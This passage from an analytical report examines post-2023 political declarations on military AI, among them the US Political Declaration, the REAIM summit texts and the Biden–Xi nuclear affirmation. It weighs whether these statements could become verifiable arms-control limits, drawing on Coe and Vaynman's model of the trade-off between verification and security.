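# Declared Norms on Military AI and Whether They Can Become Verifiable Limits

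## The statements and how they came about

Since February 2023, governments have issued a series of public statements about how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other states to endorse it. Other statements came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea began these summits in The Hague in 2023, and later ones took place in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The shortest statement of all is a single sentence on nuclear weapons that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima in November 2024. None of these texts is a treaty. Judging whether they could become limits that states can verify requires distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

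### Statements, norms and limits

Suppose a government announces that a person will always decide whether to launch a certain missile. The announcement is a non-binding statement, or political commitment. The government may lose some trust if it goes back on the statement, but the statement creates no duty under international law. If governments come to expect this conduct of one another and complain when one of them departs from it, the shared expectation is a norm. A statement does not create a norm by itself, and a norm may or may not also be law.

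The same government might then notify its neighbours before it tests the missile's software, let their officers watch an exercise, or open a hotline to their capitals. Such steps, called confidence-building measures, make a state's conduct easier to predict without changing its forces. A formal limit constrains those forces through an agreed rule, in a treaty or an equally precise document, that forbids or caps a specified activity. A treaty could, for instance, forbid connecting the missile's software to its firing circuit without a switch that only a person can close.

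Verification means collecting and judging evidence of whether a state is keeping a commitment. How much it can achieve depends on how exact the commitment is. If a commitment required a switch, an inspector could look for it. Under one measure in the Political Declaration, personnel should exercise "appropriate care", and it is hard to say what an inspector would look for or which finding would be a breach.

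### What military AI covers

Military AI covers much more than weapons. The Political Declaration defines AI broadly, as the ability of machines to do tasks that would normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, predicting events or recommending a course of action. Steene and Jenks (2023) wrote a commentary on it, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as US defence officials, and Steene had helped to develop the Declaration. They count payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion software as military AI, along with systems that gather and merge intelligence. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, adds predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when a part will fail.

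Decision-support systems are closer to the fighting. They analyse data or recommend actions while a person formally decides. Breaking Defense gives the examples of the American Project Maven and the Israeli system Gospel, which help designate targets for strikes. A person may approve every strike such software proposes and still add little judgment of their own. Steene and Jenks describe this problem as automation bias, a habit of over-trusting the machine and agreeing with it by reflex.

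An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Most states accept roughly that description, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But at the end of 2024, after more than a decade of talks, governments had still not formally agreed on a definition. They disagreed about how to describe the human role in targeting, which weapons to include, and whether the definition should contain the word "lethal".

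Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. AI could be used in this chain well before anyone gives an order, for example to sort radar and satellite data for signs of incoming missiles. The texts of 2023 and 2024 differ on whether they promise human control over the final decision alone or also over the steps that inform it.

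### From Geneva to The Hague

For most of the previous decade, diplomatic talks on military AI had covered only autonomous weapons. Diplomats met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and in 2016 its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the talks. The group works by consensus, so a few objectors can hold it up. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that by the autumn of 2023 a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, the United States and some others opposed one, and the group's output had been modest.

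Meanwhile, the United States had been developing its own approach, called "responsible AI". The Department of Defense published an AI strategy in 2018 and five ethical principles in 2020, and NATO adopted a very similar set. In January 2023 the department updated Directive 3000.09, its internal rule on autonomy in weapons. The approach is to accept that armed forces will use AI, try to make that use careful through testing, training and oversight, and treat existing international law as adequate. The Political Declaration brought this US and NATO policy to other governments, in places almost word for word. Steene and Jenks trace its measure on unintended bias to one of the Pentagon's principles and compare it with a near-identical one from NATO.

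The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first REAIM summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and announced a Global Commission to work out what responsible military AI means. Two documents date from the summit, and reports sometimes mix up their supporters.

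The summit itself produced the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), a 25-point text. In it, governments acknowledged the promise and risks of military AI, undertook to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and invited states to write national strategies. It is open to companies and research institutes as well as states. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, judged it an important first step, but very broad and mainly an encouragement to further dialogue.

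The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 countries and territories that endorsed the 2023 document, including China, the United States, Britain and France. India, Israel, Brazil, South Africa and Ukraine are not on the list, and the organisers had not invited Russia. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* also reported at the time that the United States and China had signed, though it gave the total as more than 60. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, a Ukrainian news agency's report on the 2026 summit, stated that China had endorsed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 document, which is wrong for 2023.

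### The Political Declaration

The State Department released the Political Declaration at the same summit, on 16 February. China did not endorse it and recommended working through the United Nations. This first version contained twelve sets of practices. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* highlighted one meant to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

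By the end of October 2023 the United States had not announced a single endorsing state. American officials revised the text to attract support, and the most important deletion was the nuclear provision. Palayer and Bruun explain that some governments were reluctant to sign because they thought this provision legitimized nuclear weapons. On their account, the deletion is poor evidence that any government wanted to automate nuclear launch. But it left the most widely endorsed American text on military AI with no specific commitment on the technology's most dangerous application.

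The revised Declaration contains ten measures. Endorsing states undertake, among other things, to carry out the measures, make their commitment public and continue to meet. Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration does not add to or change any state's legal obligations, and they present it as the start of a process.

On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the new text. Twelve days later the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a statement marking the start of implementation, listed 46 endorsing states, including the United States. Wang, reporting for the South China Morning Post, named Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea among them and noted China's absence.

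By March 2024, 53 states had endorsed the declaration. Breaking Defense found that they were a fairly mixed group, which included American allies such as Japan and Germany but also Austria, Bahrain, Hungary, Turkey, Ukraine, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and San Marino. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India had not endorsed it, nor had most Arab and Muslim-majority states. Later that month the endorsing states held their first plenary meeting in Maryland. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, recorded 161 participants from 60 countries, more than the 54 that had endorsed by then. Three working groups were planned, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

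In October 2024, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said the Declaration had close to 60 supporters (DefenseScoop 2024). The State Department's list, cited by Palayer and Bruun, had 58 endorsing states at the end of December 2024. That is the figure to use, with its date. The lower figures still in circulation (45, 46, 53 and 54) were mostly correct when first given.

### Seoul, September 2024

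South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Government representatives from more than 90 states took part in the ministerial meeting. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, a list of 20 points on the effects of AI on peace and security, on responsible use, and on future governance. RSIS considered it a step up from the Call to Action, and it is more concrete in places. It singles out for particular attention decision-support systems for combat, AI-enabled weapons, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

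It also returned to the subject of nuclear weapons. The fifth point, in the South Korean government text reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), states that it is "especially crucial" to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. It adds that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. This proviso seems meant to address the concerns of governments that had balked at the American provision a year earlier, since a state could now endorse human control without seeming to endorse nuclear arsenals.

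South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gave the number of supporting states as 61 just after the meeting. Palayer and Bruun later put it at 63. The endorsers included the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state that was not on the Hague list. China, India and Israel attended but declined to endorse. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

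China's decision drew the most notice because Beijing had backed the milder text of 2023. Lee's Reuters report from Seoul, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, contrasts the two decisions. A Chinese government delegation attended the ministerial dialogue before the refusal, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korean press report. China may have objected to the nuclear sentence, to another of the twenty points, or to the forum itself, given its stated preference for the United Nations, but the refusal alone does not show which.

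### Lima, November 2024

Two months later, China accepted a nuclear commitment at a bilateral meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, held alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Biden had about nine weeks left in office. The evidence for the Lima affirmation consists of separate readouts (official summaries of a meeting), in which each government gave its own account of what the two presidents had agreed.

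| Point | US readout, 16 November | First Chinese readout, 17 November, 08:28 | Chinese spokesperson's overview, 17 November, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need" | The presidents "stressed the need" | The presidents "affirmed the need" |
| Prudent and responsible development of military AI | Present | Absent | Present |
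| Addressing the risks of AI systems and making AI safer | Present | Absent | Present |

On nuclear weapons, the English versions are the same apart from one verb. The White House readout also covered military AI in general, which the first Chinese account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), did not. Less than four hours later, the ministry released *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which its spokesperson supplied the missing sentences in nearly the American wording. Both governments are therefore on record with both commitments. None of the three accounts defines human control or includes a procedure for confirming it.

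*Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (The Public's Radio, 2024) noted that China had made the nuclear statement for the first time. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the readouts and found that the American one largely repeated the previous year's, with this statement as the only notable development.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the American reasoning to reporters that day, as transcribed in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two states with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described the sentence as a starting point, saying "you need to start somewhere, basic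 principles, and build from there". He considered it nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which he took to be about how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them.

A reporter asked why Beijing had agreed after refusing the Seoul document. Sullivan would not speak for China's decision-making and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement when the presidents met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but had it now. His answer confirms that China took at least a year to accept the point but does not explain why. Part of the reason may be that the Lima sentence is narrower than the Seoul one. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out.

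Sullivan made no promises about what would follow. He said further steps would depend on China, and the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would take up this agreement or any other from the meeting.

The diplomacy continued after Biden left office, with less American support for the multilateral texts. The third REAIM summit produced a document in February 2026, and the list of those who joined it, in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that the United States and China did not join.

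| Date | Event | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | 57 countries and territories, including the US and China | India, Israel, Brazil, South Africa; Russia had no invitation |
| 16 February 2023 | US unveils first version of the Political Declaration | No announced endorsers by the end of October | – |
| 13 November 2023 | US launches implementation of the revised Declaration | 46 states including the US; 58 by the end of 2024 | China, Russia, India, Iran, North Korea (as of March 2024) |
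| 10 September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | 61 states, later 63, including the US | China, India, Israel; Russia had no invitation |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima affirmation | US and China | A bilateral statement |
| 24 December 2024 | UN General Assembly adopts resolution 79/239 on military AI | Large majority in favour | Russia and North Korea voted against in committee |
| 5 February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 45 states on Spain's list | US and China |

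## Four views of what the statements are for

Diplomats, campaigners and scholars disagree about what the statements are supposed to achieve. Some see them as first steps towards limits, and others as shared good practice that need not lead to limits. Some see them as a way of putting off binding law, and others as promises that cannot restrain a rival because nobody can check them. How one judges the record since 2023 depends partly on which view one holds. For example, a text that forbids nothing might still be a useful guide for the officers who buy and test software, even though it would make a poor treaty.

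### First steps towards limits

Biden administration officials presented the Political Declaration as something to build on. The State Department (2023), responding to Breaking Defense in March 2023, described it as a foundation for a dialogue on how armed forces can use AI responsibly. Steene and Jenks repeat the official description of it as the "beginning of a process" that should produce strong international norms, and themselves call it "an important first step, but still only a first step". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly described the revised text as a blueprint for a growing consensus rather than a treaty or a detailed framework.

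The hope rests on how governments usually behave. Negotiators find it easier to write a rule when they already have wording that their capitals have accepted. Each time a government repeats the wording, abandoning it becomes more awkward. Defence ministries write procedures to match, and the officials who run those procedures gain a reason to defend them. States can add reporting, review and perhaps inspection later without reopening the argument about principle.

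Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence for the point about wording. In a 2022 working paper for a conference reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, France, Britain and the United States undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to decisions on nuclear use. SIPRI (2025) traces the commitment from that paper to the Political Declaration and then to the Seoul Blueprint. The Seoul clause, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, repeats those nine words exactly, so more than sixty states accepted wording that three allied nuclear powers had written for themselves.

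But SIPRI also observes that governance in this area has stayed focused only on keeping a human in the loop while the technology has moved quickly. The wording spread without becoming more exact. American officials also cut it from the revised Declaration, and the Lima version was narrower.

Steene and Jenks stress that endorsing the Declaration involves work as well as a political gesture, since a government must get its armed forces to adopt the measures and put them into practice. Endorsing states also promise to release appropriate information about what they have done, and to refine the measures or add new ones. But American officials said the goal was a set of norms, and neither the State Department nor Steene and Jenks described a treaty as the end of the process. These accounts therefore support only part of the case that the statements are steps towards limits.

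The Global Commission on REAIM dates from the Hague summit. Its 17 commissioners, chaired by Byung-se Yun, included the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. From July 2024 it met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. It published its conclusions in September 2025 as *Responsible by Design*.

In the second of its five core recommendations, the Commission says states should agree "at a legally binding level" to keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control. The commissioners reason that such decisions call for moral, legal and strategic judgment. They add that the commitment would be consistent with what several nuclear powers have already declared, and a footnote lists China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States as having all committed themselves. People who regard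 the statements as first steps expect a norm to grow this way, with earlier declarations serving as grounds for a binding one. However, the footnote's two sources, the 2022 working paper and a news report on the Lima meeting, don't cover Russia.

The recommendation is also weaker than its heading suggests. Its explanation lets governments pursue the commitment through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", and a national policy declaration would usually not be legally binding. Readers have nevertheless taken the recommendation as a call for law. HCSS, the think tank that served as the Commission's secretariat, reports that Horowitz highlighted the need for a legally binding instrument at a UN event on the report. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, picked out the same recommendation when it welcomed the report.

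The Commission also suggested how checks might follow later. Governments would begin by publishing national strategies and testing standards. A yearly REAIM meeting could become a permanent dialogue, and a network of experts could keep a record of AI incidents and run a cycle of self-assessment and peer review. States would then negotiate a binding agreement on preventing AI incidents, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would include some transparency in peacetime. Beyond that, the commissioners mentioned a framework convention or, as an alternative, a non-binding framework with mechanisms for turning shared principles into measurable practices.

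The proposed incidents agreement is also the best answer to people who think good practice is enough. An air force can test its own drones thoroughly and still have little idea how they will behave when they meet another country's drones over a disputed sea, because the outcome depends on both sides. Each side therefore has a reason to want a commitment from the other.

States mostly did not take up these ideas at the A Coruña summit in February 2026. The summit document, published by REAIM, merely takes note of the Commission's report. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compared the two texts and found that the summit had adopted the Commission's general principles but only two of its five core recommendations, leaving out the binding nuclear commitment, the permanent dialogue and the expert network. RSIS was not surprised, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions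 on their arsenals and governments are wary of paying for new forums. Still, a standing dialogue is about the cheapest next step, and its omission counts against the idea that each statement prepares the way for a stronger one.

A 2025 vote at the United Nations showed a similar pattern. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear command, but every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. RSIS still considered the resolution a significant step, saying there are now some expectations about responsible conduct in a traditionally opaque field. That may be true, but only states without nuclear weapons voted for those expectations.

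### Shared good practice

Steene and Jenks's commentary also supports a more modest reading, in which the statements are worth having even if they never become limits. All states already have obligations under the law of armed conflict, and its fundamental principles are customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined a particular treaty. The Declaration does not change these obligations. On this view, armed forces mainly lack the know-how to meet them when using unfamiliar machines, and legal reviews, training and channels for reporting violations can supply some of it.

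Military AI covers so much that a rule strict enough for a missile would be absurd for payroll software, so the drafters preferred standards that rise with the stakes. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be more rigorous, and safeguards more stringent, where a failure would do more harm. They also note that autonomy can make a dangerous machine safer. Some space-launch vehicles carry AI-enabled systems that monitor the flight and can destroy the vehicle if it goes wrong. These systems react much faster than a person watching a screen. A general limit on machines acting without human approval might forbid them.

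Governments also have reasons of their own to follow good practice. No commander wants software that misidentifies targets or fails in bad weather. An American fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote claims more broadly that AI can give decision-makers better information sooner and so help them avoid unintended escalation. If that is right, a state gains from using AI well whatever its rivals do, and it needs no inspector to make it do so. The fact sheet also lists among the Declaration's goals preserving the right to self-defence and states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly, and a limit would reduce that ability.

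This reading also helps explain why the Declaration does not call for outside audits. It says a state should make the methods, data and documentation behind its military AI open to audit by its own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the drafters did not mean to suggest that anyone outside that state's defence establishment should be able to audit them. This would be a large gap in a future arms control agreement, but it may be an advantage for governments that want to compare their practices, since officials can talk more freely about their testing methods when nobody is asking to inspect the results.

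Some governments take a similar view to the drafters. Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin report in the 2026 edition of their yearbook that these governments maintain, in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, that existing law is sufficient and that diplomats should concentrate on clarifying how it applies. The United States argued in the 2025 talks that human judgment and control are useful guidance for complying with the law but are not legal requirements. It took much the same position in March 2023, when the State Department said in its response that it was interested in developing principles and good practices to help states apply humanitarian law.

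The same officials are behind the "beginning of a process" and this more limited aim, and the two are consistent because a process can consist of improving good practice. The endorsing states promised to keep refining the measures, which they could do without ever adopting a prohibition.

The drafters can answer campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons by pointing to what such a treaty would leave out. It would probably exclude software that recommends targets to a human officer, most intelligence analysis, and the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. The Declaration applies to all of these. Armed forces already use some of them, and their staff need guidance before diplomats finish negotiating. The endorsing states also undertook to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora", so a government can endorse the text and still negotiate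 a treaty elsewhere.

The weak point is the appeal to self-interest. It works well for accuracy and reliability, which every armed force wants, but less well where caution slows operations or where mistakes endanger civilians on the other side. GC REAIM observed that private investment and military demand are driving rapid innovation, often to the detriment of safe and responsible practice.

Good practice also has to be specific enough to follow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed the first version of the Declaration as a positive signal but thought it an inadequate response to the risks. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* was harsher, complaining that the text did not specify how much human oversight AI weapons require. Kathleen Hicks, then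 the deputy defence secretary, had told Gizmodo that such systems should always have "humans in the loop", which would have been a clearer standard than the Declaration's.

### A substitute for binding law

The Declaration angered campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In the same month as the Hague summit, Latin American officials met in Costa Rica and adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument containing prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* contrasted the two meetings, noting that the gathering in The Hague favoured a different approach. For Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, the problem was that the most powerful opponent of a treaty had offered governments something easier to sign just as large numbers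 of them were close to demanding one.

The campaigners hold that some weapons are unacceptable however carefully an armed force tests them, and that only a prohibition can express this. A text about responsible use, in their view, implies that all of them can be used responsibly. Stop Killer Robots objected, in a statement reported by the technology news site Gizmodo, that the Declaration "permits the development and use of Autonomous Weapons Systems, absent lines of acceptability". They also argue that a non-binding text lets a government appear constructive while it refuses to negotiate, and that the delay is harmful because armed forces that have bought such weapons will be reluctant to give them up.

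A sharper criticism is that the Declaration is deliberate obstruction. In Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’*, the Stop Killer Robots campaign calls it "toxic" and an attempt to undermine efforts to establish a treaty. The campaign's own response, *USA announces feeble Political Declaration*, is more measured. It recalls that the United States joined 70 states at the General Assembly in October 2022 in recognising serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns about autonomous weapons, and it urges Washington to act on those concerns by supporting a binding instrument.

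Human Rights Watch had held this suspicion for years. In 2019 the Geneva group was considering a plan to spend two more years working "towards developing a framework". In a statement to a consultation on the plan, Human Rights Watch (2019) called this weak and unambitious, and proposed that states "launch negotiations" on a binding requirement for meaningful human control over the use of force. It also warned that if the Geneva forum produced only talk, governments that wanted a treaty would eventually seek one elsewhere.

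Mary Wareham, the organisation's arms advocacy director, repeated the criticism in February 2023. Gizmodo's short item *Human Rights Watch* quotes her as saying that this was no time "to tinker with flawed political declarations". She also pointed out that the United States was presenting its text as an interim step although it had opposed negotiating new law on these weapons for a decade. This is the campaigners' best argument against those who see the statements as first steps, because a statement is a first step only if its author is willing to take the next one.

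The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, has the same goal but does not necessarily make the same accusation. Its president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, both called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons when the General Assembly held consultations in New York in May 2025. The ICRC also holds that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment, a view that Austria and Pakistan share and the United States rejects. These positions are compatible with thinking the Political Declaration harmless, or even useful for other kinds of military AI.

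Some of the governments and organisations that sent their views to Guterres for his 2025 report on military AI had a milder form of the same worry. As Palayer and Bruun summarise, they found initiatives outside the United Nations useful but feared that these could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive efforts. SIPRI (2025) saw a missed opportunity in states discussing autonomous weapons in one set of meetings and military AI in general in another. It expected that when the Geneva group's mandate ran out at the end of 2026, states would have to choose how to balance binding rules against political commitments.

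Wareham and Stop Killer Robots spoke on the day the Declaration appeared, so their claim that the statements would displace a treaty was a prediction. What governments did afterwards does not fit it very well. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, though the statement left open whether it should be binding. Endorsing the softer Political Declaration evidently did not stop Austria, France, Germany and Portugal from joining the 42. Austria also chaired one of the Declaration's working groups while sponsoring successive General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons.

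The United States had also opposed a treaty long before it had a declaration to offer instead, and its opposition was enough to block one in a group that works by consensus. The Declaration can hardly have caused a deadlock that was already years old. It may have made the deadlock more comfortable for the objectors, but that is harder to prove or disprove.

### Promises that nobody can check

Scholars of arms control tend to worry less about whether a promise is binding than about whether anyone can tell that a state has kept it. A government that restrains its forces because of a rival's promise takes a risk if it cannot see what the rival is doing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the most careful account of why this problem is so hard to solve. The paper is about arms in general and does not discuss military AI, but its argument applies to it fairly directly.

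Arms races are expensive, and two rivals would both be better off if they could agree on the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its good faith can open its territory to inspectors. They argue that states often refuse to do this because an inspector who can confirm compliance also learns other things. For example, a visit to check that a base holds no forbidden missiles may show the visitor how to attack the base.

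Their model has two states, one that might secretly build up its arms and one that watches. The first state pays a cost *k* to try, and succeeds in any given period with probability λ. If it tries, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. When the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the first state expects to lose by cheating. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race, and so the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. The term in square brackets is the chance that the watching state discovers the cheating, either when the new arms appear or earlier, during the attempt. The right side is what the first state expects to gain. W is what a conflict is worth to that state once it has the new arms, V is what it gets if the deal collapses and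 it is punished, and δ is the weight both states give to the future.

As a hypothetical example, let S be 10, λ be 0.2, the difference between W and V be 30, *k* be 1, and δ be close to 1. The expected gain from cheating is then 5, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 37.5 per cent. If the new arms are more valuable, so that the difference is 45, the minimum rises to 75 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

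If satellites and spies cannot provide the minimum openness needed for assurance, the first state can raise the chance of detection by letting inspectors in. But the more the inspectors see, the better the watching state would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. This maximum level is the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum needed for assurance is no higher than this maximum.

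The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying. Mistrust alone is therefore not enough to prevent arms control, and the obstacle is the other information that inspectors pick up.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because its leaders believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow them. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because the Admiralty feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. During the Cold War, American officials proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then concluded that they could not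 accept the same access to their own. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how many negotiations failed for the reason the theory gives.

The authors expect the trade-off to be worse for a capability that is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to civilian products, so warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect. Military software has all four qualities. Inspecting it can also expose a state's most valuable secrets. To confirm that a person controls a nuclear launch, an inspector might have to learn how warnings travel from sensors to leaders and how orders travel from leaders to missile crews. The same information would help an enemy interrupt those orders.

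*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the argument to agreements on advanced AI, using the example of a US–Chinese deal to declare and monitor large training runs. Daley adds that AI also improves the analysis of the data monitors collect, so records that look harmless may reveal how a laboratory works or how fast a country could mobilise its computers. A state that fears this restricts the data it hands over, which makes the other state less certain about compliance and leads it to demand more access. Better monitoring technology can therefore leave less room for agreement. Large training runs are a relatively favourable case because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity, whereas a targeting program can run on a server in a headquarters.

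Under Coe and Vaynman's inequality, promises without inspection, such as the statements of 2023 and 2024, can hold if the other side's own intelligence is good enough or if there is little to gain by breaking them. Coe and Vaynman set aside the case in which a state would not want to arm even without a deal, because then no deal is necessary. The Lima affirmation may be close to that case, given Sullivan's view that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Both governments may well keep the promise, but that would be little evidence of whether either would give up something it wanted.

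The sceptics can make the same argument to campaigners for a treaty. Making a promise legally binding does not by itself raise the chance of detecting a breach or reduce what inspectors would learn. A treaty on autonomous weapons would meet the same obstacle as the Political Declaration if nobody could tell whether a weapon's software was waiting for a human decision. The campaigners have a partial answer, because Coe and Vaynman's model treats each state as a single calculating actor and omits military lawyers, domestic courts and public disgrace, which may also restrain a government.

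Coe and Vaynman's own article offers a better answer for people who regard the statements as first steps. It identifies three things that ease the trade-off. First, the inspected state could admit a third party that reports only on compliance, although states that remember that the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection body in Iraq will be cautious. Second, better sensors can let states observe more from outside. Third, states that are generally open have less to lose from being watched.

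The trade-off can also become more or less severe within a few years. Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles failed between 1980 and 1983 but led to a treaty in 1987. In between, American officials devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones, and Soviet political leaders decided that inspections were less dangerous than their generals had claimed. If engineers could do something similar for military software, a declared norm might become a limit, and it would then be useful to have wording already agreed.

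### Five questions that divide them

The disagreements come down to five questions, and each position depends on some of them more than on others.

1. Do the texts forbid anything? A limit needs a rule that a state could be caught breaking. If the statements contain one, even a narrow one, negotiators have something to develop. If they only encourage care, the campaigners were right that no lines have been drawn, though the drafters might reply that they never meant to draw any.

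2. Has conduct followed? The case for good practice depends most on this. It requires no treaty and no inspectors, but it does require ministries to change how they test, buy and use AI. If they have carried on as before, the statements have failed even by the drafters' modest standard.

3. Do the major powers remain committed? Repetition raises the cost of reversal only if reversal is in fact costly. A United States or China that can drop a commitment without much trouble weakens the hope of gradual progress. It matters less to campaigners who would accept a treaty without them.

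4. Can anyone check compliance? Coe and Vaynman's argument makes this a question about what inspectors would learn as well as about what they could detect. The answer may differ between a nuclear launch procedure, an armed drone and a program that recommends targets.

5. Did earlier declared norms grow into limits? Here history can help to decide between those who see first steps and those who see a substitute for law. The former expect to find non-binding texts that prepared the way for treaties, and the latter expect to find texts that governments adopted in place of them.

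## What the texts require and what they leave open

A non-binding statement can be exact. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the working paper behind the nuclear wording of several later texts, France, the United Kingdom and the United States reaffirmed their moratoriums on nuclear test explosions, down to zero yield. A government that set off a device would clearly break that commitment, and foreign seismologists would detect all but the smallest explosions. The three governments also said they do not target their nuclear weapons at any other state's territory. That commitment is just as definite, but outsiders could not see a breach, because it would consist of coordinates in a missile's computer.

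These examples suggest three tests for the clauses on military AI: whether a clause rules out a specific act, whether a government could break it on any fair reading, and whether an outsider could detect the breach. Most clauses leave each government to judge its own conduct. The clauses on nuclear weapons come closest to forbidding something, though a breach would be very hard to detect.

### The ten measures

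The U.S. State Department's November 2023 text of the Political Declaration has ten measures, lettered A to J, each beginning "States should". Six pledges follow, stating what the endorsing states "will" do. One pledge is to implement the measures, so an endorsing government cannot easily dismiss them as advice, though how much it has promised depends on what each measure contains.

Measures A and H have the plainest wording. Under A, states should make sure that their armed forces adopt and implement the Declaration's principles. A ministry that endorsed the text and then did nothing would violate A. Under H, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be designed for them. Steene and Jenks explain that the vaguer the intended use, the more likely a system is to do something nobody wanted, and that a defined use gives testers something to test against. Software that sorts radar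 tracks has a well-defined use, but a general-purpose language model that staff officers consult about everything from fuel orders to enemy intentions hardly has one. A ministry could probably still satisfy H on paper by listing the model's permitted tasks.

The other eight measures all contain "appropriate", "relevant" or "unintended", and much depends on these words.

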